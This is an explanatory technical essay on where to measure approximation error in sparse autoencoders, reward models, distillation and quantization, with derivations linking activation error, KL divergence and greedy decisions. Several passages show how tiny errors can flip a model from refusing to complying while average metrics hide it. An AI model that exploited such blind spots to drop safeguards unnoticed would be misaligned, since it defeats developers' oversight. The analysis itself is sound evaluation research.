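# Measuring error in representations, outputs or decisions in AI alignment

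## Four kinds of alignment work and three places to measure their errors

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Much of the work replaces something exact with an approximation. To understand a language model, researchers rebuild its internal activity from simpler parts. Developers who cannot have a person grade every answer train a second model to predict the grades. Companies serve a small model that imitates a large one, or round off the large model's weights to save memory. Each approximation introduces an error, and researchers have to choose whether to measure it inside the model, in the probabilities the model produces, or in what it finally does. The choice matters because these measurements can disagree badly.

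### From text to a decision

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, write out the whole computation. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of blocks. Block $\ell$ computes an update $u^{(\ell)}$ from the vectors at the current position and all earlier ones, and adds it to what was there:

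$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + u^{(\ell)}$$

Inside a block, an attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. The vectors computed along the way are the model's activations, and representation space is the space they lie in. The running sum $h$ is the model's residual stream.

After the last block, the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by the LM head, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into positive probabilities that sum to one, $p_v = e^{z_v} / \sum_w e^{z_w}$. Output space is the space of these predictions about the next token.

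A decoding rule picks one token from the probability distribution, either the most probable (greedy decoding) or a random draw, and appends it to the text. The model then repeats the computation for the next token until the reply is complete. Only the complete reply gives a person something to rely on, such as a refusal or a line of code. The decision-relevant outcome is whatever that person cares about in the reply, so unlike activations and probabilities, it depends on what the model is used for.

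### The standard measures

In representation space the usual error is a squared distance. If $x$ is an activation vector and $\hat{x}$ is its approximation, the mean squared error (MSE) is the average of $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ over many tokens. Some researchers also divide by the number of coordinates, which changes only the scale. Raw MSE is hard to compare between layers because the typical length of an activation vector can differ by orders of magnitude. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) removes the scale. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the reconstruction error divided by the error of always guessing the average activation. An FVU of zero means a perfect reconstruction, and one means a reconstruction no better than the constant guess. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) uses $\mathrm{Var}(x-\hat{x})/\mathrm{Var}(x)$,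 which agrees with that definition when the errors average to zero but misses any constant offset. Lieberum and colleagues point out that FVU does not measure how the error affects the rest of the model's computation.

Output space has its own distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula for two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over a vocabulary:

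$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Its value depends on their order. Forward KL, with the original model as $P$, heavily penalizes an approximation that gives too little probability to tokens the original favors. Reverse KL swaps the two distributions and heavily penalizes an approximation that puts probability on tokens the original rates as unlikely.

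The other common output measure is the change in cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\log p$ for the token that actually comes next in some text, so a rise means worse prediction. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe a rescaled version called loss recovered:

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\mathrm{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the original model's loss, $H^*$ is its loss when approximations replace the activations, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace them. A score of one means the approximation leaves the loss unchanged. The average loss can stay about the same even when predictions change, because an approximation can raise the probability of some correct tokens and lower that of others. KL divergence is never negative at any position, so these changes add up instead of cancelling. KL divergence equals the expected change in loss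 when the next tokens are sampled from the original model's distribution, but real text is not sampled that way.

Refusal rate, a decision-relevant outcome, is the share of a set of requests that a model declines. Whether a high rate is good depends on which requests are in the set. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, which reports test results for that model, gives separate rates for harmless responses to requests that break the company's usage rules and for refusals of benign requests. Anthropic still used both measures for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models answer questions from supplied documents, similarly distinguishes false refusals, where the documents support an answer, from missed refusals, where they do not. The plain refusal rate counts every refusal, right or wrong, so two models can have the same rate but decline different requests.

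Regret is the amount of true value lost by acting on an approximation. The term comes with another, policy, which means the model seen as a rule for choosing outputs. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, write $J(\pi)$ for the average true reward of the answers that policy $\pi$ gives, and define regret as

$$\frac{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - J(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - \min_{\pi'} J(\pi')}$$

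where $\pi'$ ranges over all policies within a fixed KL divergence of the starting model. Zero means that $\pi$ is as good as any policy within that limit, and one that it is as bad. Nobody can compute the best policy exactly, so Wen and colleagues estimate the loss with a ratio: the gain in true reward from optimizing the approximate reward, divided by the gain from optimizing the true reward with the same settings. This ratio runs the opposite way from regret, since a value near one means that little was lost.

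### What each kind of work approximates

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) approximate activations. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents the usual motivation, which is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, probably because a model stores more concepts than it has neurons. An SAE is a small separate network meant to separate these concepts. Its encoder turns the activation vector into a much longer list of features, $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$, in which ReLU sets negative values to zero. Its decoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of directions, one per active feature: $\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$. Training minimizes $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$, the squared error plus a penalty that keeps most features at zero. This formula doesn't directly measure the outcomes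 people want. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) hope that researchers will use SAEs to detect jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), explain hallucinations, and check whether a model pursues hidden goals. Karvonen and colleagues give an extreme case in which an infinitely wide SAE with a single active feature per token could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly and still reveal nothing about the model.

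Reward models approximate human judgment. Their training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) follows the standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $e^{r_1}/(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the answers' scores. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer for a prompt would change no predicted preference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that a reward model is a proxy built from comparisons and gives no absolute measurement. Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test cases in which the better answer gets the top score. Their goal, however, is a policy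 with low regret, meaning one whose answers people prefer. A reward model only scores answers, so its errors affect behavior only when somebody optimizes against those scores. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N candidate answers and the user gets the highest-scoring one, so a wrong score matters only if it changes which candidate wins. In reinforcement learning, the scores change the policy's weights, and therefore all the answers it gives later. For this reason, Wen and colleagues treat reward model error and policy regret as separate quantities.

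Distillation approximates a whole model, the teacher, with another, usually smaller model, the student. The most direct method works in output space, training the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token at each position in a text. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) writes the loss as a cross-entropy between the two distributions and shows that it equals the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL divergence. The student cannot change the teacher's entropy, so minimizing the loss minimizes the divergence. When the teacher's probabilities are unavailable, as they often are behind a commercial interface, the student trains on text the teacher has written, and the target at each position is the token the teacher chose. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) contrasts matching single tokens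 with matching the probabilities of complete sequences. Matching sequences is closer to the purpose of distillation, since people use whole replies and want the student to keep the teacher's abilities and conduct, including what it refuses.

Quantization approximates a model's numbers using fewer bits. Storing a weight in 4 bits leaves sixteen possible codes, and the simplest method, round-to-nearest, moves each weight to the closest value on the resulting grid. The error therefore starts in the weights and passes into activations, logits and probabilities. According to *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025), early methods minimized the weight error $\lVert W-\hat{W}\rVert$, while more recent ones minimize the error in a layer's output. *SEPTQ* (2026) gives the second objective as $\lVert WX-\hat{W}X\rVert^2$, where the columns of $X$ are sample inputs to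 the layer. The objective changed because errors in different weights can reinforce or cancel one another once the layer multiplies them by an input. GPTQ, a widely used method, exploits this by rounding one column of the weight matrix at a time and adjusting the remaining columns to compensate. It measures error in representation space, one layer at a time, whereas users want the compressed model to answer as the original did.

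### When errors grow and when they do no harm

All four kinds of work thus minimize an error in one space to improve an outcome in another. We therefore need to know when a small error in one space becomes a large one in another, and when a large error is harmless. One way to measure how much an error grows is an amplification factor, the number by which the error is multiplied from one space to the next.

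Even when the output probabilities of a model and its compressed copy are fully known, the effect of the copy's error depends on how the system turns probabilities into words. Suppose the first word of a reply settles whether a model refuses. On one request, the original model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.51 and "Sure" 0.49, and the copy reverses these probabilities. The KL divergence is only about 0.0008 nats, yet under greedy decoding the copy complies where the original refused. On another request, the original gives "Sorry" 0.99 and the copy gives it 0.80. This divergence is about 0.18 nats, more than two hundred times as large, but under greedy decoding both models refuse. Under random sampling, the second error has the larger effect, because it lowers the chance of a refusal by nineteen percentage points, compared with two for the first.

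### Choosing the space and choosing the inputs

Every measure so far is an average, and an average needs a set of inputs. This is a separate choice from the choice of space. Song and Zheng make the separation explicit for distillation with a general loss, given here without its optional weights:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\mu}\left[ D\big(q(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big) \right]$$

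The divergence $D$ measures the difference between the teacher's distribution $q$ and the student's distribution $\pi_\theta$, and $d_\mu$ is the distribution of partial texts $s$ on which they are compared. If the partial texts come from the teacher, they may never contain the student's mistakes, so the student may get no guidance on how to continue after making one. On-policy distillation takes the partial texts from the student instead. It can keep the same KL divergence, so the error is still measured in output space and only the partial texts change.

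The other three kinds of work involve the same choice. McDougall and colleagues first trained their SAEs on activations from ordinary pretraining text, then on chat data so the SAEs could be used with chat models. The loss still measured squared error in representation space. In quantization, *Activation Denoising* (2026) distinguishes methods that tune each layer on the inputs it would receive in the original model from methods that use the slightly wrong inputs it receives once earlier layers are quantized. A developer can test a reward model on a fixed collection of answers or on the answers produced during optimization, which may be quite different.

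A fault in the inputs can be mistaken for a fault in the space where error is measured. Suppose an SAE has a low mean squared error on web text, but a chat model stops refusing dangerous requests when researchers replace its activations with the SAE's reconstructions. Squared distance may be the wrong measure because it gives no special weight to the few directions that control refusal. Or the measure may be adequate, but the SAE may not have learned those directions because the web text it was trained on contains hardly any dangerous requests. The first problem calls for a different loss and the second for different training data, so an experiment that changes both at once cannot show which problem was responsible.

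## What theory says about errors in activations, outputs and decisions

An error in a model's activations passes through two steps before it reaches the user: the model converts activations to probabilities, and decoding converts probabilities to text. The model's layers are mostly smooth functions, so calculus describes their effect on a small error well. Greedy decoding is not smooth, and in a long reply the model's earlier mistakes also become part of its input.

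### The local rule

Let $x$ be an activation vector at some layer, $\hat{x}$ its approximation, and $d = \hat{x} - x$ the error (from here on $d$ is a vector, not a number of coordinates). The remaining layers turn $x$ into logits $z$ with probabilities $p$, and they turn $\hat{x}$ into logits $z + \delta$. Putting both into the formula for KL divergence, with the original model first, gives an exact expression:

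$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log \sum_v p_v e^{\delta_v} - \sum_v p_v \delta_v$$

If every logit shifts by the same amount, the two terms cancel, which is right because the softmax ignores a common shift. For small $\delta$ the linear parts cancel too. What remains is half the variance of $\delta_v$ when token $v$ has probability $p_v$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F \delta, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^\top$$

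$F$ is the Fisher information matrix of the softmax. It weights each token by its probability, so a small change to the logit of a token that the model considers nearly impossible hardly registers. The last ingredient is the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activations. For a small error $\delta \approx Jd$, and therefore

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top J^\top F J\, d$$

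Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) derive this rule for language models in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*. The formula is second-order, but it does not include the network's own curvature, meaning the second derivatives of the logits. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) explains that this curvature is multiplied by the slope of the KL divergence, which is zero where the two models agree. The matrix $J^\top F J$ is therefore the exact second derivative at zero error, even though computing it takes only first derivatives of the network.

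A small error changes cross-entropy loss in proportion to its size, whereas KL divergence grows with the square of the error. This is because the loss's gradient with respect to the logits is $p$ minus a vector with a one at the token that came next and zeros elsewhere, which is rarely zero. When Mudarisov and colleagues perturbed the activations of open models, adding the quadratic term to a linear prediction of the loss made almost no difference. The quadratic rule predicted KL divergence well once the errors were large enough to stand out from numerical noise.

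A vocabulary of two tokens, each with probability 0.5, shows why an error's direction matters. The output depends only on the difference between the two logits, and if the error shifts that difference by $\Delta$, the rule becomes $D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \Delta^2/8$. In a direction with sensitivity 10, each unit of activation error moves the logit difference by 10, so an error of length 0.1 shifts it by 1 and gives a KL divergence of about 0.12 nats. An error of the same length in a direction with sensitivity 0.1 shifts the difference by 0.01 and gives about 0.0000125 nats. The squared error is 0.01 in both cases, but the KL divergences differ by a factor of nearly 10,000.

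With more tokens and more coordinates, the eigenvalues of $J^\top F J$ replace these sensitivities. Among errors $d$ of a given length, the worst lies along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ and produces an output error of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_1 \lVert d \rVert^2$. The quadratic term in the output error is zero for directions in which $J$ moves all logits equally or not at all, which Mudarisov and colleagues call prediction-null. They also use the eigenvalues to bound the error from compression. If an approximation reproduces the components of an activation change along the top $k$ eigenvectors and drops the rest, the dropped part contributes at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{k+1}$ times its squared length to the quadratic term.

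Mean squared error ignores these differences between directions. This would do little harm if approximation errors pointed in random directions, because the average KL divergence would be proportional to the average squared error. But there is no reason to expect a sparse autoencoder's errors to be random. Training rewards it for reproducing the directions in which activations vary most, and the output may be more sensitive to others. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) calls this an objective-metric mismatch, meaning that minimizing Euclidean reconstruction error need not preserve distances in the model's predictions.

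### Where the local rule stops holding

The rule takes its derivatives at one point, so it works only while the error is small enough to leave them roughly unchanged. Even if the logits were linear in the activations, the rule would fail for large enough errors because the softmax is nonlinear. For two tokens, the exact expression above shows how far off the rule is.

| Starting probability of the top token | Shift in the logit difference | KL by the local rule (nats) | Exact KL (nats) |
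|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.120 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 12.5 | 4.31 |
| 0.99 | 1, toward the rival | 0.0050 | 0.0070 |
| 0.99 | 10, toward the rival | 0.50 | 5.30 |

The local rule overstates large errors when the model starts out evenly split between tokens and understates them when it starts out confident. In this example it understates them by a factor of more than ten, because the weight that $F$ gives to the rival token reflects that token's low probability before the error. By this rule, a model that refuses a request with 99% probability looks insensitive to error. That is correct for small errors, but the rule does not apply to errors large enough to reverse the refusal.

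Mudarisov and colleagues also assume that the logits have bounded second derivatives near $x$. This holds for smooth activation functions as long as the normalization steps don't divide by something close to zero. It can fail for ReLU, which many SAEs and some language models use, because ReLU's derivative jumps at zero. A prediction-null direction is also null only to first order. A long enough step along it can switch on a neuron that was off, and the original Jacobian then no longer describes the network.

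### Errors passing through later layers

The same activation error can cost more at one layer than at another, since $J$ covers all the layers still to come. *FishBack* (2026) gives the relation between neighbouring layers. If $K_\ell$ is the matrix $J^\top F J$ at layer $\ell$, and $A_\ell$ is the Jacobian of the step from layer $\ell$ to layer $\ell+1$, then

$$K_\ell = A_\ell^\top K_{\ell+1} A_\ell$$

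Small effects in individual layers therefore multiply. Suppose each of 30 layers lengthens an error by 10%. The error ends up about 17 times as long, and the KL divergence, which depends on the squared length, is about 300 times what the original error would have caused at the last layer. If each layer shortened the error by 10% instead, less than a twentieth of its length would remain. The recursion alone doesn't determine whether errors grow or shrink in a trained model, because that depends on the matrices $A_\ell$ and on the direction of the error.

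Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, study the question for sparse autoencoders, using a bound that they call a certificate. They replace the activations at one layer with SAE reconstructions and run the rest of the model unchanged. They then try to bound the original model's expected loss on new text using measurements of this patched model. With $L(M)$ for the original model's expected loss, the bound has the form

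$$L(M) \le \hat{L}_{\mathrm{SAE}} + \hat{\epsilon} + \Delta\,\hat{\eta} + (\text{sampling term})$$

$\hat{L}_{\mathrm{SAE}}$ is the measured loss of a patched model whose SAE may use only features that appeared in a separate calibration text. $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the patched model with all features available. $\hat{\eta}$ is the share of test sequences on which the SAE uses a feature missing from the calibration text. Each such sequence can raise the loss by at most $\Delta$, the width of the range of possible losses. This range is finite because the researchers first mix the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution. The sampling term accounts for chance variation in the test data and shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of sequences. The argument relies mostly on the triangle inequality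 and is useful because it separates the ways an SAE can fail.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out that measuring the original model directly gives a tighter bound. For Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, the direct bound is 5.5 bits per token, against 7.9 bits through an SAE at layer 30. Measuring through the SAE is therefore useful only as a test of the SAE. They count the SAE as passing if the bound is below 16.97 bits, the value for uniform guessing over the vocabulary. Layers 20, 24, 28 and 30 can pass, but layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 cannot, however much test data one collects, because their measured terms alone add up to more than 16.97 bits. Enlarging the calibration text from 0.28 to 2.24 million tokens cut the share of sequences with a missing feature from 25% to 0.3% and lowered the layer-30 bound from 12.1 to 7.9 bits.

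The test is easy to pass. The SAE at layer 20 passes even though the patched model's most probable token matches the original's at only 36% of positions. The certificate bounds only the average loss, so the model's choices can still change at many positions.

To find out why early layers do so badly, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ran both the original activation and its reconstruction through successive blocks and measured the KL divergence after each. Reconstructions at layers 4 and 8 started with a noticeable error, which grew sharply within one or two blocks and exceeded 11 bits by the end. Those at layers 12 to 20 started closer to the original but drifted away over more blocks. At layers 24 to 30, the divergence started low and stayed nearly flat. Late layers thus had better reconstructions and less amplification, and the shorter path to the output does not explain the whole difference. This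 pattern may not be general, because the certificates for GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller model, hardly varied with depth. Each layer also has its own SAE, whose errors differ in size and direction, so the curves depend on the SAEs as well as the model's layers.

### Similar outputs from dissimilar activations

It is harder to infer activation error from output error than the reverse. Within one model, a small KL divergence does not guarantee a small activation error, because even a large error in a prediction-null direction leaves the probabilities unchanged. Multiplying every final activation vector by an invertible matrix and undoing the change in the LM head also leaves every prediction the same. For two separately trained models, it therefore makes more sense to ask whether some linear map carries one model's representations onto the other's than to measure the distance between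 them.

When the predictions are identical, the answer is yes under a mild condition. Consider models of the form

$$p(y \mid x) \propto e^{f(x)^\top g(y)}$$

where $x$ now stands for the whole input, $f(x)$ is the final vector and $g(y)$ is the row of the LM head for label or token $y$. Earlier work had proved that if two such models agree on every input, their final vectors differ only by an invertible linear map, provided that the vectors $f(x)$ and the differences between the rows $g(y)$ span the whole space. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, asked whether nearly equal predictions imply nearly equivalent representations. They proved that with KL divergence as the measure they do not. For any positive $\epsilon$, however small, there are two models within $\epsilon$ of each other in KL divergence whose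 final vectors are far from any linear relation. The proof needs only more labels than dimensions, which language models satisfy easily. It allows $f$ and $g$ to be any functions that arbitrarily large networks can compute.

In two dimensions, the rows $g(y)$ in this construction can be pictured as spokes of equal length around a wheel, one for each label. Each input's final vector lies closest in angle to the spoke of its most probable label, so the inputs form clusters around the spokes. The second model assigns the same spokes to the labels in a different order and moves each cluster along with its label. Every input keeps its angle to its own label's spoke but gets new neighbours, and for a suitable reordering no linear map can undo the change. The models disagree only on the probabilities of neighbouring labels. Lengthening all the spokes shrinks these probabilities toward zero and makes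 both models nearly certain of the same label. In a simulation, lengthening the spokes from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats. The mean canonical correlation, which is one when a linear map relates two sets of vectors perfectly, never rose above 0.001.

The same property of $F$ explains both this result and the local rule. KL divergence gives almost no weight to improbable tokens, even though their logits can hold much of the information about how a model arranges its representations.

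A proof that such pairs exist does not show that training produces them. Nielsen and colleagues looked for the effect in image classifiers whose final vectors had only two dimensions. They trained the classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. In one training run the "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another between "automobile" and "horse". The two models had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, and a canonical correlation of 0.55. But the KL divergence between them was about 1.1 nats, which means their predictions differed considerably. The experiment therefore shows that trained models with equal performance can have different representations, but not that trained models with nearly equal predictions can. Two dimensions also force the clusters into a ring, where the order of neighbours matters more than it would with thousands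 of dimensions. In synthetic experiments by the same researchers, wider networks learned more similar representations.

Nielsen and colleagues define a stricter distance, the log-likelihood variance distance, under which similar outputs can guarantee similar representations. It uses log-probabilities, so the difference between one in a million and one in a thousand counts heavily. For each label, it rescales the two models' log-probabilities and measures how much their difference varies across inputs. It does the same for each input across labels, then takes the worst case. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$ and certain matrices are invertible, then the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale where zero means equivalent, is at most $2n\epsilon$ for $n$-dimensional vectors. The factor $n$ makes the guarantee weak. With 4,096 dimensions, it is informative only if $\epsilon$ is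 below about 0.00012, and even the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for it to apply.

A simpler distance appears in a sequel by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. Its square is the mean squared difference between the two models' logits, after shifting each model's logits to average zero. A small value guarantees nearly linearly related representations. It also guarantees a small KL divergence, since the squared logit distance is always at least twice the divergence. In the other direction the guarantee needs every probability in both models to be at least some $\tau > 0$, and then

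$$d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $\tau$ cannot exceed 0.00001, so the factor is at least 53 million. A KL divergence of 0.001 nats would then allow a squared logit distance of 53,000, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

Linear probes are interpretability tools that use a simple classifier to read a concept from a model's activations. We can hope to find the same concepts in a student only if its representations resemble its teacher's. In distillation experiments on bird images by Nielsen and colleagues, students trained on KL divergence learned to classify the birds, but probes recovered attributes such as crest colour from their activations at barely above chance. Students trained on logit distance kept most of that information. However, they also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so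 the KL-trained students' poor probe results may be partly due to incomplete training.

### From probabilities to a choice

Under greedy decoding, the effect of an output error depends on the margin between the two most probable tokens. In the earlier refusal example, their probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49, so an error of 0.0008 nats was enough to reverse the choice. Lowering the top token's probability from 0.99 to 0.60 is an error of about 0.46 nats, more than 500 times as large, but the model still chooses the same token.

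A short calculation turns the margin into a safety limit. Suppose the top token has probability $a$ and the runner-up $b$. The cheapest way to produce a tie, measured by the KL divergence from the original model, is to give both tokens $(a+b)/2$ and leave the others alone. This costs

$$a \log \frac{2a}{a+b} + b \log \frac{2b}{a+b} \;\ge\; \frac{(a-b)^2}{2(a+b)}$$

An approximation always keeps the greedy choice at a position if its KL divergence there is below a limit set by the probabilities of the top two tokens. The limit is 0.0002 nats when those probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, and 0.64 nats when they are 0.99 and 0.01. A KL divergence of 0.1 nats therefore cannot change the choice in the second case but is far more than enough to change it in the first.

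An activation error changes the decision when it moves the logit difference toward the other option by more than the logit margin, $\log(a/b)$. For probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, this margin is about 0.04. In the earlier example, an error of length about 0.004 is enough in the direction of sensitivity 10, but the error must be 100 times as long in the direction of sensitivity 0.1. No single amplification factor can describe how activation errors become decision errors, because near a tie an arbitrarily small activation error can change the decision.

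Random sampling is less sensitive to small changes in probability. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event changes by at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. At 0.0008 nats that is two percentage points, the same as the change from 0.51 to 0.49. A small KL divergence at a position therefore guarantees that sampled choices there keep nearly the same frequencies.

Because margins vary, KL divergence and agreement on the top token can rank two approximations differently. In Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's measurements of Llama-3-8B, reconstructions at layer 24 had a slightly lower KL divergence than those at layer 28 (2.96 bits against 3.06), but preserved the top token less often (at 47% of positions against 50%). How often rounding a model's weights changes its choices also has to be measured.

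### Averages and rare decisive tokens

Researchers usually report the average KL divergence over many tokens, which can hide a large divergence at one of them. If the average over $N$ tokens is $\kappa$, a single token can have a divergence as high as $N\kappa$. For example, an average of 0.001 nats over a 1,000-token reply allows a divergence of 1 nat at the first token, which is more than enough to switch a model from refusing with 99% probability to complying.

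A copy with a lower average error can behave worse. Suppose copy A of a model matches the original at 999 of 1,000 positions but reverses a 0.99 to 0.01 preference at the remaining one, where the model decides whether to refuse. The error there is about 4.5 nats, which averages to only 0.0045 over all positions, yet copy A gives the opposite answer under greedy decoding. Copy B is off by 0.01 nats at every position, so its average is more than twice as high. If the original's top token leads by at least 20 percentage points everywhere, the limit derived above is at least 0.02 nats. Copy B's error stays below that limit, so under greedy decoding it reproduces the original reply word for word.

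The problem gets worse when researchers average over ordinary text, where few passages contain a decision of this kind. If one token in 100,000 decides whether a model refuses, an error of 4.5 nats on every such token adds only 0.000045 nats to the average. A developer who relies on the average could fail to notice that the model has stopped refusing entirely. Developers can avoid this by reporting the highest values alongside the mean, or by reporting the divergence separately at the decisive positions, though someone has to know where those positions are.

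### Errors that compound over a reply

Small chances of departure also add up. If an approximation departs from the original's choice with probability 0.001 at each token, independently of the others, the chance of at least one departure is about 10% in 100 tokens and $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or 63%, in 1,000 tokens. To keep the chance at 5% over 1,000 tokens, the rate would have to be near 0.00005 per token. Many departures are harmless, such as a synonym or a different comma. But every later prediction depends on text that the original model would not have written, so it matters whether the approximation recovers afterwards.

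Imitation learning, the study of how a learner can copy a teacher's actions from examples, has a theory of exactly this. In its terms the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that training only on the teacher's own sequences leads to a regret bound that grows with the square of the length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as follows. Let each of $T$ steps have a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ now stand for the expected total cost. If the learner $\pi$ disagrees with the teacher $\pi^*$ with probability $\epsilon$, averaged over states that the teacher visits, then

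$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The learner's chance of departing from the teacher at any point is at most $T\epsilon$, and after a departure it may go wrong on every remaining step, for a loss of at most $T$. The expected loss is therefore at most $T^2\epsilon$. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) writes this out as a sum over the time of the first error. With an error rate of 0.0001, and assuming the learner never recovers, the sum gives an expected loss of about 0.5 steps in a sequence of 100 and about 48 steps in a sequence of 1,000, so making the sequence ten times as long increases the loss nearly a hundredfold. In some problems the loss does grow this way, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions.

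The linear bound measures disagreement on the states that the learner itself visits:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u T \epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. When the teacher can recover within a few steps, for example by correcting a wrong digit on the next line of a calculation, $u$ is a small constant and the total cost grows in proportion to the length $T$. When a single mistake ruins everything that follows, as when the learner deletes the only copy of a needed file, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again.

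The learner needs examples from its own states to get a small $\epsilon$ on them. Ross and colleagues propose DAgger, in which the learner acts, the teacher labels each state the learner reached with the action it would have taken, and the learner retrains on all the examples collected so far. Their guarantee assumes a strongly convex training loss and roughly $uT$ rounds. It also depends on how well any policy available to the learner can match the teacher on the collected states, so the guarantee is weak if the learner is too small for the task. On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models.

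The quadratic bound is less discouraging than it looks, for two reasons that Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, make precise. Part of the growth comes from charging a cost at every step. If a grader only marks the whole reply right or wrong, the total at stake is 1 and not $T$, and the bound drops to $T\epsilon$. The other part comes from treating the per-token error rate as fixed. Training with the log loss, the usual objective for language models, fits the probability of whole sequences. For a deterministic teacher, Foster and colleagues show that the regret is then at most of order

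$$\frac{R \log |\Pi|}{n}$$

where $R$ is the range of the total reward, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner chooses among, and $n$ the number of teacher sequences. The length appears nowhere, except through $R$ if rewards accumulate. The result requires that the learner can represent the teacher exactly and uses the same parameters at every step. Under these conditions, they prove, training on the learner's own states brings no general improvement.

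KL divergence also gives a guarantee over whole sequences. The divergence between two models' distributions over complete replies is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, measured on text from the original model. At an average of 0.0001 nats per token, the sum over 1,000 tokens is 0.1 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability that a sampled reply has any given property, such as being a refusal, can then differ between the models by at most about 22 percentage points. At 0.001 nats per token, the limit is 71 points, which is close to useless.

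On-policy distillation often beats training on a teacher's text, even when student and teacher share an architecture and the student could in principle copy the teacher exactly. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest that this is because the teacher makes random mistakes, and developers want a student as good as the teacher would be without them. In their model, the teacher acts well with probability $1-\eta$ at each step and otherwise draws from a noise distribution. Learning from the teacher's recorded sequences then takes a number of examples that grows exponentially with length once $\eta$ is larger than about one over the length, because few long sequences are free of noise. With a 1% chance of noise per step, only about one in 23,000 sequences of 1,000 steps has none. If the student instead acts and the teacher comments on each state,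 every comment is useful by itself, and the required number of rounds grows only with the square of the length. This result assumes that the learner knows the noise rate and distribution. When the noise is unknown, Sriraman and colleagues have a guarantee only if the noise-free teacher is deterministic.

*Projected Distillation* (Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues, 2026) gives a regret bound that covers both the linear and quadratic regimes. In its method, a stronger model corrects a student's failed answer with as few changes as possible, and the student is trained on the correction. If the correction changes $m$ tokens of an answer of length $H$, the bound contains a term $\eta m H$, where $\eta$ now measures how much changing one earlier token can affect the expected loss at a later step. This term grows linearly with $H$ if the correction changes only a handful of tokens, and quadratically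 if it rewrites the whole answer. The bound is useful only if $\eta$ is small, meaning that no single earlier token has much effect on later loss. If changing one word, say "Sorry" to "Sure", can move the loss at a later step from zero to its maximum, then $\eta$ equals that maximum, and a single edit makes the term as large as the worst possible regret.

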